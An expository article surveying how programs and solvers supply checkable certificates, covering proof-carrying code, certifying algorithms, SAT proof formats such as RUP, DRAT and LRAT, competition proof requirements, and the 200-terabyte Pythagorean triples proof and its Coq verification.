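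The ban on backward jumps also made the proofs much easier, because it ruled out loops. To handle a loop, the supplier must provide an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. The result was 1,610 bytes long, passed the check in 3.6 milliseconds and ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version in C. But they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

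Compilers can remove much of this obstacle when the policy follows a programming language's type system. Necula explains in a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, that the invariants then mostly list the types of the values in each register, which a compiler already knows. He also shows how to extend a policy beyond memory. To keep its files private, a host can forbid a program to send anything over the network after reading a local file. The host's procedure tracks the sequence of reads and sends and requires a proof, at each send, that no read came before it. This policy also blocks a program that reads a harmless file and then sends something unrelated.

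### Moving the rules out of the trusted base

A host that uses proof-carrying code must still trust the rules that suppliers may use in proofs and the procedure that generates the formulas. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) counted about 26,000 trusted lines in a version that handled Java programs, 23,000 of them in the formula generator. Other researchers had found that one of this system's typing rules was unsound, so an unsafe program might pass the check.

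Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, developed a "foundational" version that removes the generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. The host supplies only basic logic and arithmetic, a description of how the processor executes instructions, and a definition of safety. The supplier can still use typing rules, but must first prove them from these foundations.

In this version, the host describes the processor as a relation between each state of the registers and memory and the state that follows it. This relation deliberately omits illegal instructions and access to forbidden memory, so a program that attempts either has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The program is represented as machine code, a list of whole numbers, so the theorem applies to exactly what the processor will run.

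In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues built a minimal checker for Sparc programs to find out how small the trusted part could be.

| Trusted component | Lines |
|---|---|
| Parser | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Storage and handling of proofs | 111 |
| Main program, input, output and error messages | 97 |
| **C program, total** | **803** |
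| Meaning of the processor's instructions | 1,005 |
| Encoding of the instructions as numbers | 460 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Logic | 135 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Specification, total** | **1,865** |
| **Trusted base, total** | **2,668** |

By comparison, the systems that ran Java programs at the time had between 50,000 and 200,000 trusted lines. The specification makes up more than two-thirds of the minimal checker, and an error in it would lead the host to check the wrong theorem. Appel and colleagues had no independent version to compare it with, but they suggested testing the description of the machine instructions against a real processor.

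Appel and colleagues also had to consider a supplier who was trying to deceive the host. Robert Pollack had argued in earlier work on proof checking that a compiler bug was unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof. They replied that an attacker could study the checker and its compiler, find a bug and design a proof to exploit it. They therefore avoided library functions and kept the checker small enough for a patient reader to inspect the 3,900 machine instructions it compiled to.

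With Appel's minimal checker, a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Necula had reduced proofs to about one-eighth of the size of the machine code, excluding the Java type descriptions that the supplier also had to send. He did this by letting the host do part of the search for a proof. The supplier sent a string of bits that specified which choice to make at each fork, and wrong bits would only cause the search to fail.

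Wu and colleagues tried to keep both the checker and the proofs small. The supplier first sends a set of rules with a full proof that each is sound. The host checks these proofs once and can then use the rules on many programs. They demonstrated this with a toy language in which a program counts as safe if its result is even. One rule is that the sum of two even numbers is even. For the program "let x = 4; let y = x + 8; x + y", the host can apply the rule to x + 8 and then to x + y, without a new proof from the axioms of arithmetic. The extra machinery added only 366 lines, bringing the trusted base to just over 3,000 lines.

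### Certifying one answer at a time

Proof-carrying code covers every run of a program, but often a user only needs to know that one answer is right. A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with each answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues knew of more than 100 such algorithms when they wrote their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2010, final version 2011). They argued that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks.

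Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, two of the survey's four authors, came to this view through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a test of whether a graph (a set of points joined by edges) can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing without crossings of a graph that had failed the test. The algorithm was correct, but their implementation contained a mistake that took them days to find. They then changed the program to output a justification for either answer. For a "no", it now gave a part of the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings.

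A simpler example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be colored red and green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. The coloring certifies a "yes", and a closed loop with an odd number of edges certifies a "no". In a graph with the edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E, the algorithm colors A red, its neighbors B and C green, and then D and E red, recording which point gave each its color. It finds that the edge D–E joins two red points. It then follows the records back from D and E to A and obtains the loop A–B–D–E–C–A, which has five edges.

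The checker confirms that these edges are in the graph and form a loop of odd length. Colors must alternate along the loop, so if A is red, B is green, D red, E green and C red. The last edge joins C to A, so A would also have to be green. A user who follows this argument can trust the "no" without knowing the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop. Only the algorithm's designer needs that theorem, to be sure that a certificate always exists.

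The greatest common divisor of two numbers also has a short certificate. Dividing both numbers by the proposed answer shows that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. Euclid's algorithm finds the answer by repeated division, and an extended version also returns two whole numbers x and y for which xa + yb equals the greatest common divisor of a and b. For 252 and 198 the divisions are:

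- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 × 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 × 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 × 18

The last remainder before zero is 18. Working back through the equations gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so the certificate is the pair 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 1,008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so no common divisor can be larger. If a faulty program returned 9, it could not produce a certificate, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

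For harder problems the checker can be much shorter than the program. LEDA's program for finding a maximum matching, the largest set of edges with no shared endpoints, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The program that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossings has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. At first Mehlhorn and Näher relied on these checkers being simple enough for a programmer to get right. Between 2011 and 2014 researchers formally verified some of them, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) covers three, including the one for maximum matching.

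McConnell and colleagues also proved that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying with little loss of speed, provided that the program has to work on every input. The certificate consists of the program, its correctness proof and a record of the run. They admit that this method is not practical, since people mostly want certificates when they can't get a correctness proof.

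The result fails for some programs that rely on an assumption about their input. One example is running a given program on the assumption that it will eventually stop. A certifying algorithm for this task would always have to return either a certified output or a proof that the assumption is false, so it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### Who pays for the proof

These schemes worked because the receiver decided in advance exactly what needed proving. The packet-filter policy had four short rules, and a question such as "is this graph bipartite?" is unambiguous. The supplier could choose any method of proof but could not change the theorem. Necula and Lee suggested letting a supplier propose a new policy, but only if the receiver could establish that the policy implied some basic notion of safety.

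The supplier also did the difficult work. Necula considered this reasonable, since the supplier usually has more computing power and knows more about why the code is safe. Some later proposals for AI systems divide the work in the same way. But moving the work to the supplier does not reduce it, and in his textbook chapter Necula calls producing the annotations and proofs the main challenge. In general a person has to help, and more complex policies require more of that help.

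This probably explains much of why proof-carrying code never became general practice. For simple policies, suppliers had easier alternatives. Necula and Lee expected digital signatures to be faster to check and much faster to produce, even though a signature doesn't show that a program is safe. Java and Microsoft's .NET platform adopted a weaker form of the idea, in which programs carry type declarations that help the host check them. Packet filters with full proofs had run only about 25% faster than machine code with inserted checks, a modest gain given the work of writing invariants by hand.

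Linux later took the opposite approach with eBPF, a successor to the BSD Packet Filter. Suppliers send no proof, so a verifier inside the operating system must determine whether the code is safe without one. Bugs have let malicious programs get past this verifier, and most Linux distributions allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) proposes dropping the separate verifier. Programmers would write extensions in the safe part of Rust, and a small runtime system would handle properties that are hard to establish in advance, such as whether a program finishes. Suppliers would not have to prove anything, but the host would have to trust the Rust compiler and the runtime system.

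## 2003 to 2017: how SAT solvers came to write checkable proofs

SAT solvers avoided the extra work that held back proof-carrying code, because their search already produces most of the proof. By the time a solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has derived a long list of intermediate clauses and only has to write them to a file. Users had reason to want that file, since a bug could make the solver answer "unsatisfiable" for a circuit that has a fault. In *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas*, Goldberg and Novikov (2003) thought it unlikely that anyone would write a bug-free modern solver, and proposed a way to check its answers instead.

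### Unit propagation and clause learning

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a unit clause is a clause with a single literal, which any satisfying assignment must make true. Unit propagation makes that literal true, removes every clause that contains it, and deletes its negation from all other clauses. This can create new unit clauses, so the procedure repeats until no unit clause remains or some clause is empty. An empty clause is a conflict because no assignment can make it true.

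With a and b in place of x and y, Pollitt's small unsatisfiable formula has these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not-b
3. not-a or b
4. not-a or not-b

None of them is a unit clause, so propagation cannot start. A clause-learning solver therefore guesses a value, for example that a is false. Clause 1 then shrinks to b, so b must be true, which leaves clause 2 with no literals. The solver responds to this conflict by adding a clause that rules out the guess, here "a", and starts again. The learned clause makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and clause 4 has no literals left. This second conflict does not depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

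In a large formula, a solver may make many guesses before it reaches a conflict, and only some of them cause it. If setting p to true and q to false is enough to cause the conflict, the solver can learn the clause "not-p or q" and avoid that combination from then on, whatever the values of the other variables. Heule, Kullmann and Marek note in *Solving very hard problems* that a solver's speed also depends on deleting most of its learned clauses during the run.

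### Reverse unit propagation

Goldberg and Novikov's certificate lists the learned clauses in the order the solver learned them. To test a clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation on the formula and the earlier learned clauses. If this produces a conflict, no assignment can satisfy the formula and the earlier clauses but falsify the new one, so the new clause follows from them. In *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, Van Gelder (2012) extended these proofs and gave the format its usual name, reverse unit propagation (RUP).

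The RUP proof for the four clauses above has two lines, the clause "a" and the empty clause:

- For the clause "a", the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 makes b true, and clause 2 has no literal left. The checker accepts "a" as clause 5.
- For the empty clause, the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 makes b true, and clause 4 has no literal left. The checker accepts the empty clause, which completes the proof.

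The checker would reject a proof that consisted only of the empty clause. That clause follows from the original four, but none of them is a unit clause, so unit propagation cannot start. Unit propagation is a weak form of reasoning, so a proof needs enough intermediate clauses for it to verify each step. A solver's learned clauses meet this condition because the solver found each of them by unit propagation. Assuming that a learned clause is false recreates the situation that led to the conflict from which the solver learned it.

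The main alternative was to record every step of resolution, a rule that combines "x or p" and "not-x or q" into "p or q". Checking such a proof is simpler, but a solver may need many resolution steps to derive one learned clause. Goldberg and Novikov compared the two kinds of proof on formulas from hardware verification, though their figures for resolution are lower bounds.

| Formula | Steps in the resolution proof | Literals in the learned clauses |
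|---|---|---|
| 5pipe | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 7pipe | 436 million | 60 million |
| fifo8_400 | 4.6 billion | 336 million |

Writing the learned clauses to disk took about 10% of the solver's running time and required only a small change to its code. Checking them typically took two to three times as long as solving the formula.

An accepted proof does not show that the solver is free of bugs. Goldberg and Novikov point out that a solver may derive a clause by mistake, and the checker may still accept it because it follows from clauses the solver had already deleted. The answer "unsatisfiable" is then still correct.

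### Steps that preserve only satisfiability

Solvers also simplify formulas, and some simplifications add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. Such a step is safe if it never turns a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. In 2012 Matti Järvisalo, Marijn Heule and Armin Biere published a test for such steps, called RAT, for "resolution asymmetric tautology". Heule, Kullmann and Marek, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give the definition, which amounts to this:

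Let C be a clause that contains a literal l, called the pivot. C has the RAT property on l with respect to a formula F if, for every clause D in F that contains not-l, adding D's other literals to C gives a clause that passes the RUP test.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek leave the proof that adding C preserves satisfiability as an exercise. If an assignment satisfies F but not C, every literal of C is false, including l. Changing the value of l's variable makes l true, so C holds, and only clauses that contain not-l could have become false. For any such clause D, the RUP test showed that F implies "C or the rest of D". The original assignment satisfies F and makes every literal of C false, so it must make some literal in the rest of D true. That literal belongs to a different variable, because the format forbids clauses that contain both a literal and its opposite, so it stays true after the change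 and D still holds. The changed assignment therefore satisfies both F and C, so F with C added is satisfiable whenever F is.

Now suppose a solver wants a new variable x to stand for "a and b". It adds three clauses:

- x or not-a or not-b
- not-x or a
- not-x or b

The clause "x or not-a or not-b" passes with x as the pivot, because no clause contains not-x yet and there is nothing to test. For "not-x or a", the pivot is not-x. Only the clause just added contains x, and combining the two gives "not-x or a or not-a or not-b". The checker would have to assume that a and not-a are both false, which is an immediate conflict, so "not-x or a" passes. The clause "not-x or b" passes in the same way.

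The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, because every solution to the old formula still works with the right value of x. But the two formulas are not equivalent. If the old formula has a solution with a and b both true, it allows x to be either true or false, because it does not mention x, while the new formula allows only x true. Cook and Reckhow used abbreviations like this one to keep pigeonhole proofs short. A RUP proof cannot introduce them, because it can only add clauses that follow from the existing ones.

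### Deletions and checking backwards

The DRAT format combines the RAT test with deletions. Heule (2016) explains in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* that each line of a DRAT file either adds a clause or, if it starts with the letter d, deletes one. An added clause must have the RAT property, with its first literal as the pivot. The empty clause has no first literal, so it must pass the RUP test. Deletions need no test, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

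The format includes deletions mainly to save time. A solver may learn hundreds of thousands of clauses but keep only a fraction of them at once. If the proof omits the deletions, the checker must keep every learned clause to the end and search a growing list each time it propagates. With the deletions, it works on roughly the same formula as the solver did. According to the University of Texas at Austin page for DRUP, an earlier format that added deletions to RUP, including them can reduce checking time significantly.

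The standard checker is DRAT-trim, which Nathan Wetzler, Heule and Warren Hunt released in 2014. It tests the proof from the end, using a method from Goldberg and Novikov's paper:

1. Read the proof up to the empty clause, adding and deleting clauses as instructed.
2. Test the empty clause, and mark every clause that contributed to the conflict.
3. Go back through the proof one line at a time, restoring each deleted clause and removing each added one.
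4. If the clause just removed has a mark, test it against the clauses that remain, and mark those that the test used. If it has no mark, skip it.

The checker can safely skip unmarked clauses because the derivation of the empty clause never relied on them. In Goldberg and Novikov's experiments, between 34% and 94% of learned clauses needed testing. *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022) shows a DRAT-trim run in which 156,638 of 244,611 added clauses were necessary, along with only 8,499 of the formula's 32,270 original clauses. Those 8,499 clauses are unsatisfiable by themselves, so they can help an engineer see why the formula has no solution. DRAT-trim also propagates with marked clauses first, which tends to keep the number of new marks low. According to ACL2 Seminar's *DRAT-trim* (2014), checking a proof takes about as long as solving the formula.

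DRAT-trim departs from the format's definition by ignoring instructions to delete unit clauses, because keeping these clauses makes checking faster. An extra clause can only help in a RUP proof, but it can make a RAT test fail, because that test covers every clause that contains the negated pivot. Heule warns that ignoring such a deletion can turn a valid proof into an invalid one or vice versa, and DRAT-trim prints a warning when it ignores one.

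### How the competition came to require proofs

Developers of SAT solvers compete in an annual contest that ranks programs by how many formulas they solve and how fast. The rules of SAT Competition (2013) disqualified a solver for reporting "unsatisfiable" if another solver had shown the formula to be satisfiable. This rule could catch an error only when another solver found a satisfying assignment, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" on a formula that no other solver could solve would have counted as a success.

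SAT Competition (2011) had a separate track for certified results. In 2013 the organizers extended the requirement to the main tracks for unsatisfiable formulas, where a result counted only if the checker accepted its proof. A rejected proof did not disqualify the solver. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), entrants could submit resolution proofs but all chose a format based on RUP, and in 2014 the organizers accepted only DRAT. A few proofs that year exceeded the local storage limit of 100 gigabytes, so the organizers began to support a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020).

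The decisive change came in 2016, when the SAT Competition's main track began counting an "unsatisfiable" result only if the solver also produced a valid DRAT proof (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, *SAT Competition 2016*, 2017). The rule kept one of the strongest solvers out of the main track because it used BreakID to remove symmetric solutions and could not write proofs. It entered the No-Limits track instead and won, solving 178 formulas to the runner-up's 162.

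Comparing error rates before and after 2016 would mean little, because the earlier rules could miss wrong answers on the hardest formulas. A related contest for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which formulas can also contain arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning, gives some idea of what can happen without proofs. In *SMT-COMP 2016*, Weber (2016) reported 79 incorrect answers in that year's main track, all from three solvers, with 65 from one of them. Weber asked entrants to report cases in which the competition's own tools or labels were at fault.

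The best figures for SAT solvers after the change come from *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, by Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues. They used the checker DRAT-trim on CryptoMiniSat's proofs for 241 formulas that the solver had reported as unsatisfiable. DRAT-trim processed 225 successfully, ran out of time on 12, crashed on 3 and could not verify 1. When a proof fails, users know not to rely on that result, a warning they would not have had from the solver alone. The answer may still be correct, since the solver may have made its mistake while writing the proof.

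By 2025 the SAT Competition organizers gave a solver 5,000 seconds and the checking tools 45,000, and they counted a formula as unsolved if checking ran out of time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, added categories for solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned. These solvers cannot win the regular prizes, but in the main track they must supply the same certificates as any other entry.

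### LRAT: telling the checker where to look

DRAT proofs are easy for solvers to write but fairly hard to check. To test a single clause, the checker may have to propagate thousands of unit clauses, finding each one in a formula with perhaps a million clauses. Fast checkers do this with elaborate data structures, which make them harder to trust. In 2017 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT, which adds hints that list the clauses to use, in order.

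LRAT numbers the variables, so a is 1, b is 2 and not-a is −1. It also numbers the clauses, starting with the original ones, and gives each added clause a new number. The proof for the four-clause example becomes two lines, "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0".

| Line | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 1 0 1 2 0 | 5 | The new clause is clause 5 |
| | 1 | It contains the literal a |
| | 0 | The clause ends |
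| | 1 | With a false, clause 1 makes b true |
| | 2 | Clause 2 has no literal left, which is a conflict |
| | 0 | The hints end |
| 6 0 5 3 4 0 | 6 | The new clause is clause 6 |
| | 0 | The clause ends without any literals, so it is the empty clause |
| | 5 | Clause 5 makes a true |
| | 3 | Clause 3 makes b true |
| | 4 | Clause 4 has no literal left, which is a conflict |
| | 0 | The hints end |

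The checker now looks up each clause in the hints instead of searching for unit clauses, and strikes out the literals that are already false. If nothing remains, it has found the conflict and accepts the new clause. If one literal remains, it makes that literal true and moves on to the next hint. If two or more remain, the hint is wrong and the checker rejects the proof. A wrong hint, whether accidental or deliberate, can therefore make the checker reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one.

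A clause that needs the RAT test takes a longer line. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues use a formula with four variables and eight clauses:

1. a or b or not-c
2. not-a or not-b or c
3. b or c or not-d
4. not-b or not-c or d
5. not-a or not-c or not-d
6. a or c or d
7. not-a or b or d
8. a or not-b or not-d

The line "9 1 0 -2 6 8 -5 1 8 -7 6 1 0" adds the clause "a". This clause fails the RUP test because assuming a is false leaves every remaining clause with at least two literals. For the RAT test, the checker has to consider the three clauses that contain not-a (2, 5 and 7). The negative numbers in the line identify these clauses, and each number is followed by the hints for its clause.

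| Part of the line | What the checker assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| −2 6 8 | a false, b true, c false | Clause 6 makes d true; clause 8 has no literal left |
| −5 1 8 | a false, c true, d true | Clause 1 makes b true; clause 8 has no literal left |
| −7 6 1 | a false, b false, d false | Clause 6 makes c true; clause 1 has no literal left |

The checker must also scan the formula to confirm that the line lists every clause containing not-a. Otherwise, an attacker could omit the one clause that fails the test.

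Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing the hints directly would slow solvers down and require complicated code, so they had DRAT-trim add the hints while checking a DRAT proof. Nobody then has to trust DRAT-trim, because a much simpler program checks its output. In their experiment, DRAT-trim processed 225 proofs successfully, but a verified checker rejected 11 of the resulting LRAT files. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues inspected the smallest of these by hand and confirmed that they were invalid. The error may have arisen in the conversion, so the formulas could still be unsatisfiable. In 2025 Codel and colleagues reported that checking a proof generally took about as long as solving the formula, but that checking LRAT was much faster. Because LRAT files are simple and fast to check, they became the usual input for verified checkers, including those that researchers used on the 200-terabyte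 proof about Pythagorean triples.

### Counting and symmetry

DRAT can express every step of a typical solver, but some kinds of reasoning, such as counting, are awkward in clauses. VeriPB, a newer format and checker, replaces clauses with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "a or not-b" becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1. A proof may add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, or divide them and round so that the result still follows.

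An example with three pigeons and two holes shows the advantage. Let p, q and r be 1 if pigeon 1, 2 or 3 is in the first hole, and 0 otherwise. The clauses that forbid sharing the first hole become p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2p + 2q + 2r ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives p + q + r ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. By the same argument, the second hole holds at most one pigeon, so the two holes hold at most two. But each of the three pigeons must be in some hole, which is a contradiction. The same method gives short proofs for any number of pigeons.

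Symmetry is the more serious problem in practice. If the holes are interchangeable, every arrangement has many mirror images, and a solver wastes time ruling out each one. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that keep only some of them. A common method treats each assignment as a binary number and keeps it only if it is no larger than its mirror image. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025) describes symmetry breaking as notoriously difficult to implement correctly, which makes certificates especially valuable. DRAT can justify breaking a single symmetry, but nobody knows whether there is a general way for it to justify breaking more.

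The RAT test is difficult to use with several symmetries because it allows only one repair. If an assignment breaks the new clause, changing one variable must fix it without breaking anything else, including the clauses that the solver added for earlier symmetries. VeriPB's "dominance" rule allows repeated repairs. Each repair must preserve a core set of constraints, normally the original formula, and produce an assignment that is strictly smaller in a fixed order. A repair may break a constraint added for another symmetry, which then requires another repair. The process must end with an assignment that satisfies every constraint, because the assignments keep getting smaller and there are only finitely many.

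Bart Bogaerts and colleagues published this rule in 2023, but their way of comparing assignments needed coefficients as large as 2⁹⁹⁹, a 301-digit number, for 1,000 variables. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced these coefficients with extra variables that record how far two assignments agree. In their experiments, this made producing and checking proofs orders of magnitude faster.

In *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) consider dominance proofs too complicated to implement and too slow to check. They instead use substitution redundancy, a generalization of RAT in which a repair can exchange many variables at once. For example, to add the clause "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1", the proof specifies an exchange of holes 1 and 2, which turns any valid arrangement with pigeon 1 in hole 1 into one with pigeon 1 in hole 2. Their method adds only unit clauses. It removes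 less of the search than the binary-number method on unsatisfiable formulas, but slows the solver less on satisfiable ones.

VeriPB was one of three options for proof checking in the 2025 SAT Competition, and the competition's *Output Format* (2026) also lists a verified checker for substitution redundancy. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 main track combined the symmetry breaker Satsuma with the solver Kissat and solved 276 formulas. Ten years earlier, the symmetry breaker BreakID could compete only in a track that did not require proofs. The organizers of the PB26 competition (2026), a contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, announced in April that the latest version of VeriPB was a complete rewrite with a new proof format that was not yet fully documented. The new checkers can still read the previous version's proofs.

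Certificates are still a burden for solvers that run on many processors and exchange learned clauses. The 2026 parallel track required a satisfying assignment for satisfiable formulas but no proof for unsatisfiable ones. The SAtRes group won that track and also entered a version that checked its proofs while running. That version performed much worse, partly because it used a different underlying solver. The group has since presented PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check parts of a proof at the same time.

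### Certificates for richer logics

An SMT solver must certify its reasoning about arithmetic and other data as well as its reasoning about clauses. Consider a formula that requires "x < y or x < z", together with y ≤ x and z ≤ x. A SAT solver that treats each comparison as an independent true-or-false variable finds a satisfying assignment. An SMT solver's arithmetic component then adds two clauses, one ruling out x < y together with y ≤ x, and the other ruling out x < z together with z ≤ x. With these, unit propagation reaches a conflict. A RUP checker can confirm that conflict but not the two added clauses. To justify the clause about x and y, a proof can sum the two inequalities to get x + y < x + y, a contradiction. Arrays, text and other kinds of data need their own rules, so an SMT checker must be larger than a SAT checker.

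SMT solvers can compete without producing proofs. The rules of SMT-COMP (2026) list five tracks, none of them for proofs, although one checks satisfying assignments. Hardware model checkers test whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state, and since 2024 their competition has required entrants in one of its main tracks to supply certificates. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025) cites the SAT Competition as a precedent for this requirement. In first-order logic, which adds statements about "all" and "some" objects, *ProoVer-2026* (2026) announced the first contest for proof checkers, with 50 valid proofs and 50 flawed ones. The organizers did not fully specify what makes a proof correct and left entrants to decide the doubtful cases.

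## 2016 to 2025: the 200-terabyte proof and the verified checkers that followed

In May 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek announced that a SAT solver had answered a long-standing question about coloring whole numbers. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and newspapers called it the largest mathematical proof ever. Few people could have stored it, so the researchers published a much smaller file from which others could rebuild it. Verified checkers have since confirmed this proof and a larger one, but researchers now often delete such proofs as soon as a program has checked them.

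### Coloring the Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. Earlier work had found such a coloring only for the numbers up to 7,664. Heule and colleagues proved that one exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The answer to Graham's question is therefore no, because coloring all the numbers would require coloring the first 7,825.

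The positive half has a short certificate, a list of colors that a computer can check in a second. The negative half has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings, a number with 2,356 digits. To write the problem as a formula, Heule and colleagues gave each number n a variable xₙ, which is true if n is blue and false if it is red. Each triple then needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
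- not-x₃ or not-x₄ or not-x₅

The first clause fails only if all three numbers are red, and the second only if all three are blue. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A 19-line C program writes them out.

Many of these clauses can be removed without affecting whether a valid coloring exists. The number 3 belongs only to the triple 3-4-5, so if a coloring works for all the other triples, some color for 3 will make 3-4-5 work too. Without 3-4-5, the number 5 belongs only to 5-12-13, so that triple can also be removed, and then 13 belongs only to 13-84-85. Heule and colleagues removed 2,136 triples in this way, which left 14,672 clauses.

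Removing triples needs no justification in the negative half, because if no coloring satisfies the remaining clauses, none satisfies all of them. In the positive half, a coloring the solver finds for the smaller formula may leave some of the removed triples all one color, so the removal must be justified. Restoring the triples in reverse order, and recoloring 13, then 5, then 3 where necessary, repairs the coloring.

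Swapping red and blue turns any valid coloring into another valid one, so Heule and colleagues could also fix the color of one number in advance. They chose 2,520 because it appears in more triples than any other number, and made it blue.

### Cube-and-conquer

The formula was still far too hard for a clause-learning solver to solve in one piece. Heule and colleagues split it into a million cases using cube-and-conquer, a method that Heule, Kullmann and two others had developed a few years earlier. Each case is defined by a cube, which is a set of literals that the solver assumes are all true. For example, the three cubes "a", "not-a and b" and "not-a and not-b" cover every possible assignment, so if the formula is unsatisfiable under each of them, it is unsatisfiable.

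A "look-ahead" solver chooses the variables on which to split. It tries both values of a candidate variable, runs unit propagation and scores how much each value simplifies the formula. Here the score depended on the clauses that shrank from three literals to two. The solver then picks the variable with the highest product of the two scores. A variable that scores 10 and 10 (product 100) beats one that scores 40 and 2 (product 80), because splitting on the second would leave one case almost as hard as before. Heule and colleagues stopped splitting a case when it had about 3,000 two-literal clauses, so some cubes have only 12 literals and others have 49.

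This first split took about 1,000 seconds on one processor core. A second split divided each of the million cases into thousands of smaller ones, and a clause-learning solver worked through these in turn, keeping the clauses it learned. On average, each of the million cases took 79 seconds to split, 48 seconds to solve and 61 seconds to check. Splitting and solving took 35,000 CPU hours (hours of work by one core), which 800 cores completed in about two days. The choice of variables greatly affected this total. Heule and colleagues had expected to need 300,000 CPU hours with the look-ahead solver's default scoring for such formulas.

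### Rebuilding the proof

The full proof has three parts. The first justifies the simplifications and the fixed color. The second, which accounts for nearly all of the 200 terabytes, refutes the million cases one by one. The third negates each cube and derives a contradiction from the resulting clauses, which shows that the cubes cover every assignment. For the three cubes in the example, these clauses are "not-a", "a or not-b" and "a or b". The first clause makes a false and the second then makes b false, which contradicts the third clause.

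Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share. Heule and colleagues therefore published only the cube files, which record how they split the problem, in 68 gigabytes. To recheck the result from these files, a reader has to:

1. Generate the original formula and check the short proof of the simplifications.
2. Run a modified version of the solver Glucose on the cube files to produce the million refutations again. This takes about 13,000 CPU hours.
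3. Check the refutations with DRAT-trim, which takes about 16,000 CPU hours.
4. Check that the cubes cover every assignment.

With 800 cores, this takes about a day and a half. The cube files save the reader the work of choosing the splits, which took more than 60% of the original computing time, but the reader still has to solve every case, so the files are weaker than a true certificate. They may also be hard to get now, since Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead in August 2026.

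### The verification in Coq

Readers of the 2016 proof had to trust DRAT-trim and several steps that nobody had formally verified. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp replaced these steps with proofs in Coq, now called Rocq.

| What readers had to trust in 2016 | What the Coq version supplies |
|---|---|
| An informal argument that the formula expresses the problem | A proof that any valid coloring of the whole numbers satisfies the formula |
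| The C program that wrote the formula | A program derived from the Coq definitions, which wrote an equivalent formula |
| DRAT-trim's check of the simplifications | A proof that removing triples and fixing one color do not affect whether the formula is satisfiable |
| An informal argument for cube-and-conquer | A proof that if every case fails and the cubes cover all assignments, the formula is unsatisfiable |
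| DRAT-trim's check of the refutations | A new checker, with a proof that it is sound |

The verification took more computing time than the original solution. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues spent 508 CPU days rebuilding the solver's proofs and 871 adding hints to them. The verified checker then ran for another 2,608 CPU days, for a total of about 11 CPU years. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that the hints, written in GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT, increased the files from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker read each proof a little at a time, so it never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. Checking that the million cubes cover every assignment took 12 minutes.

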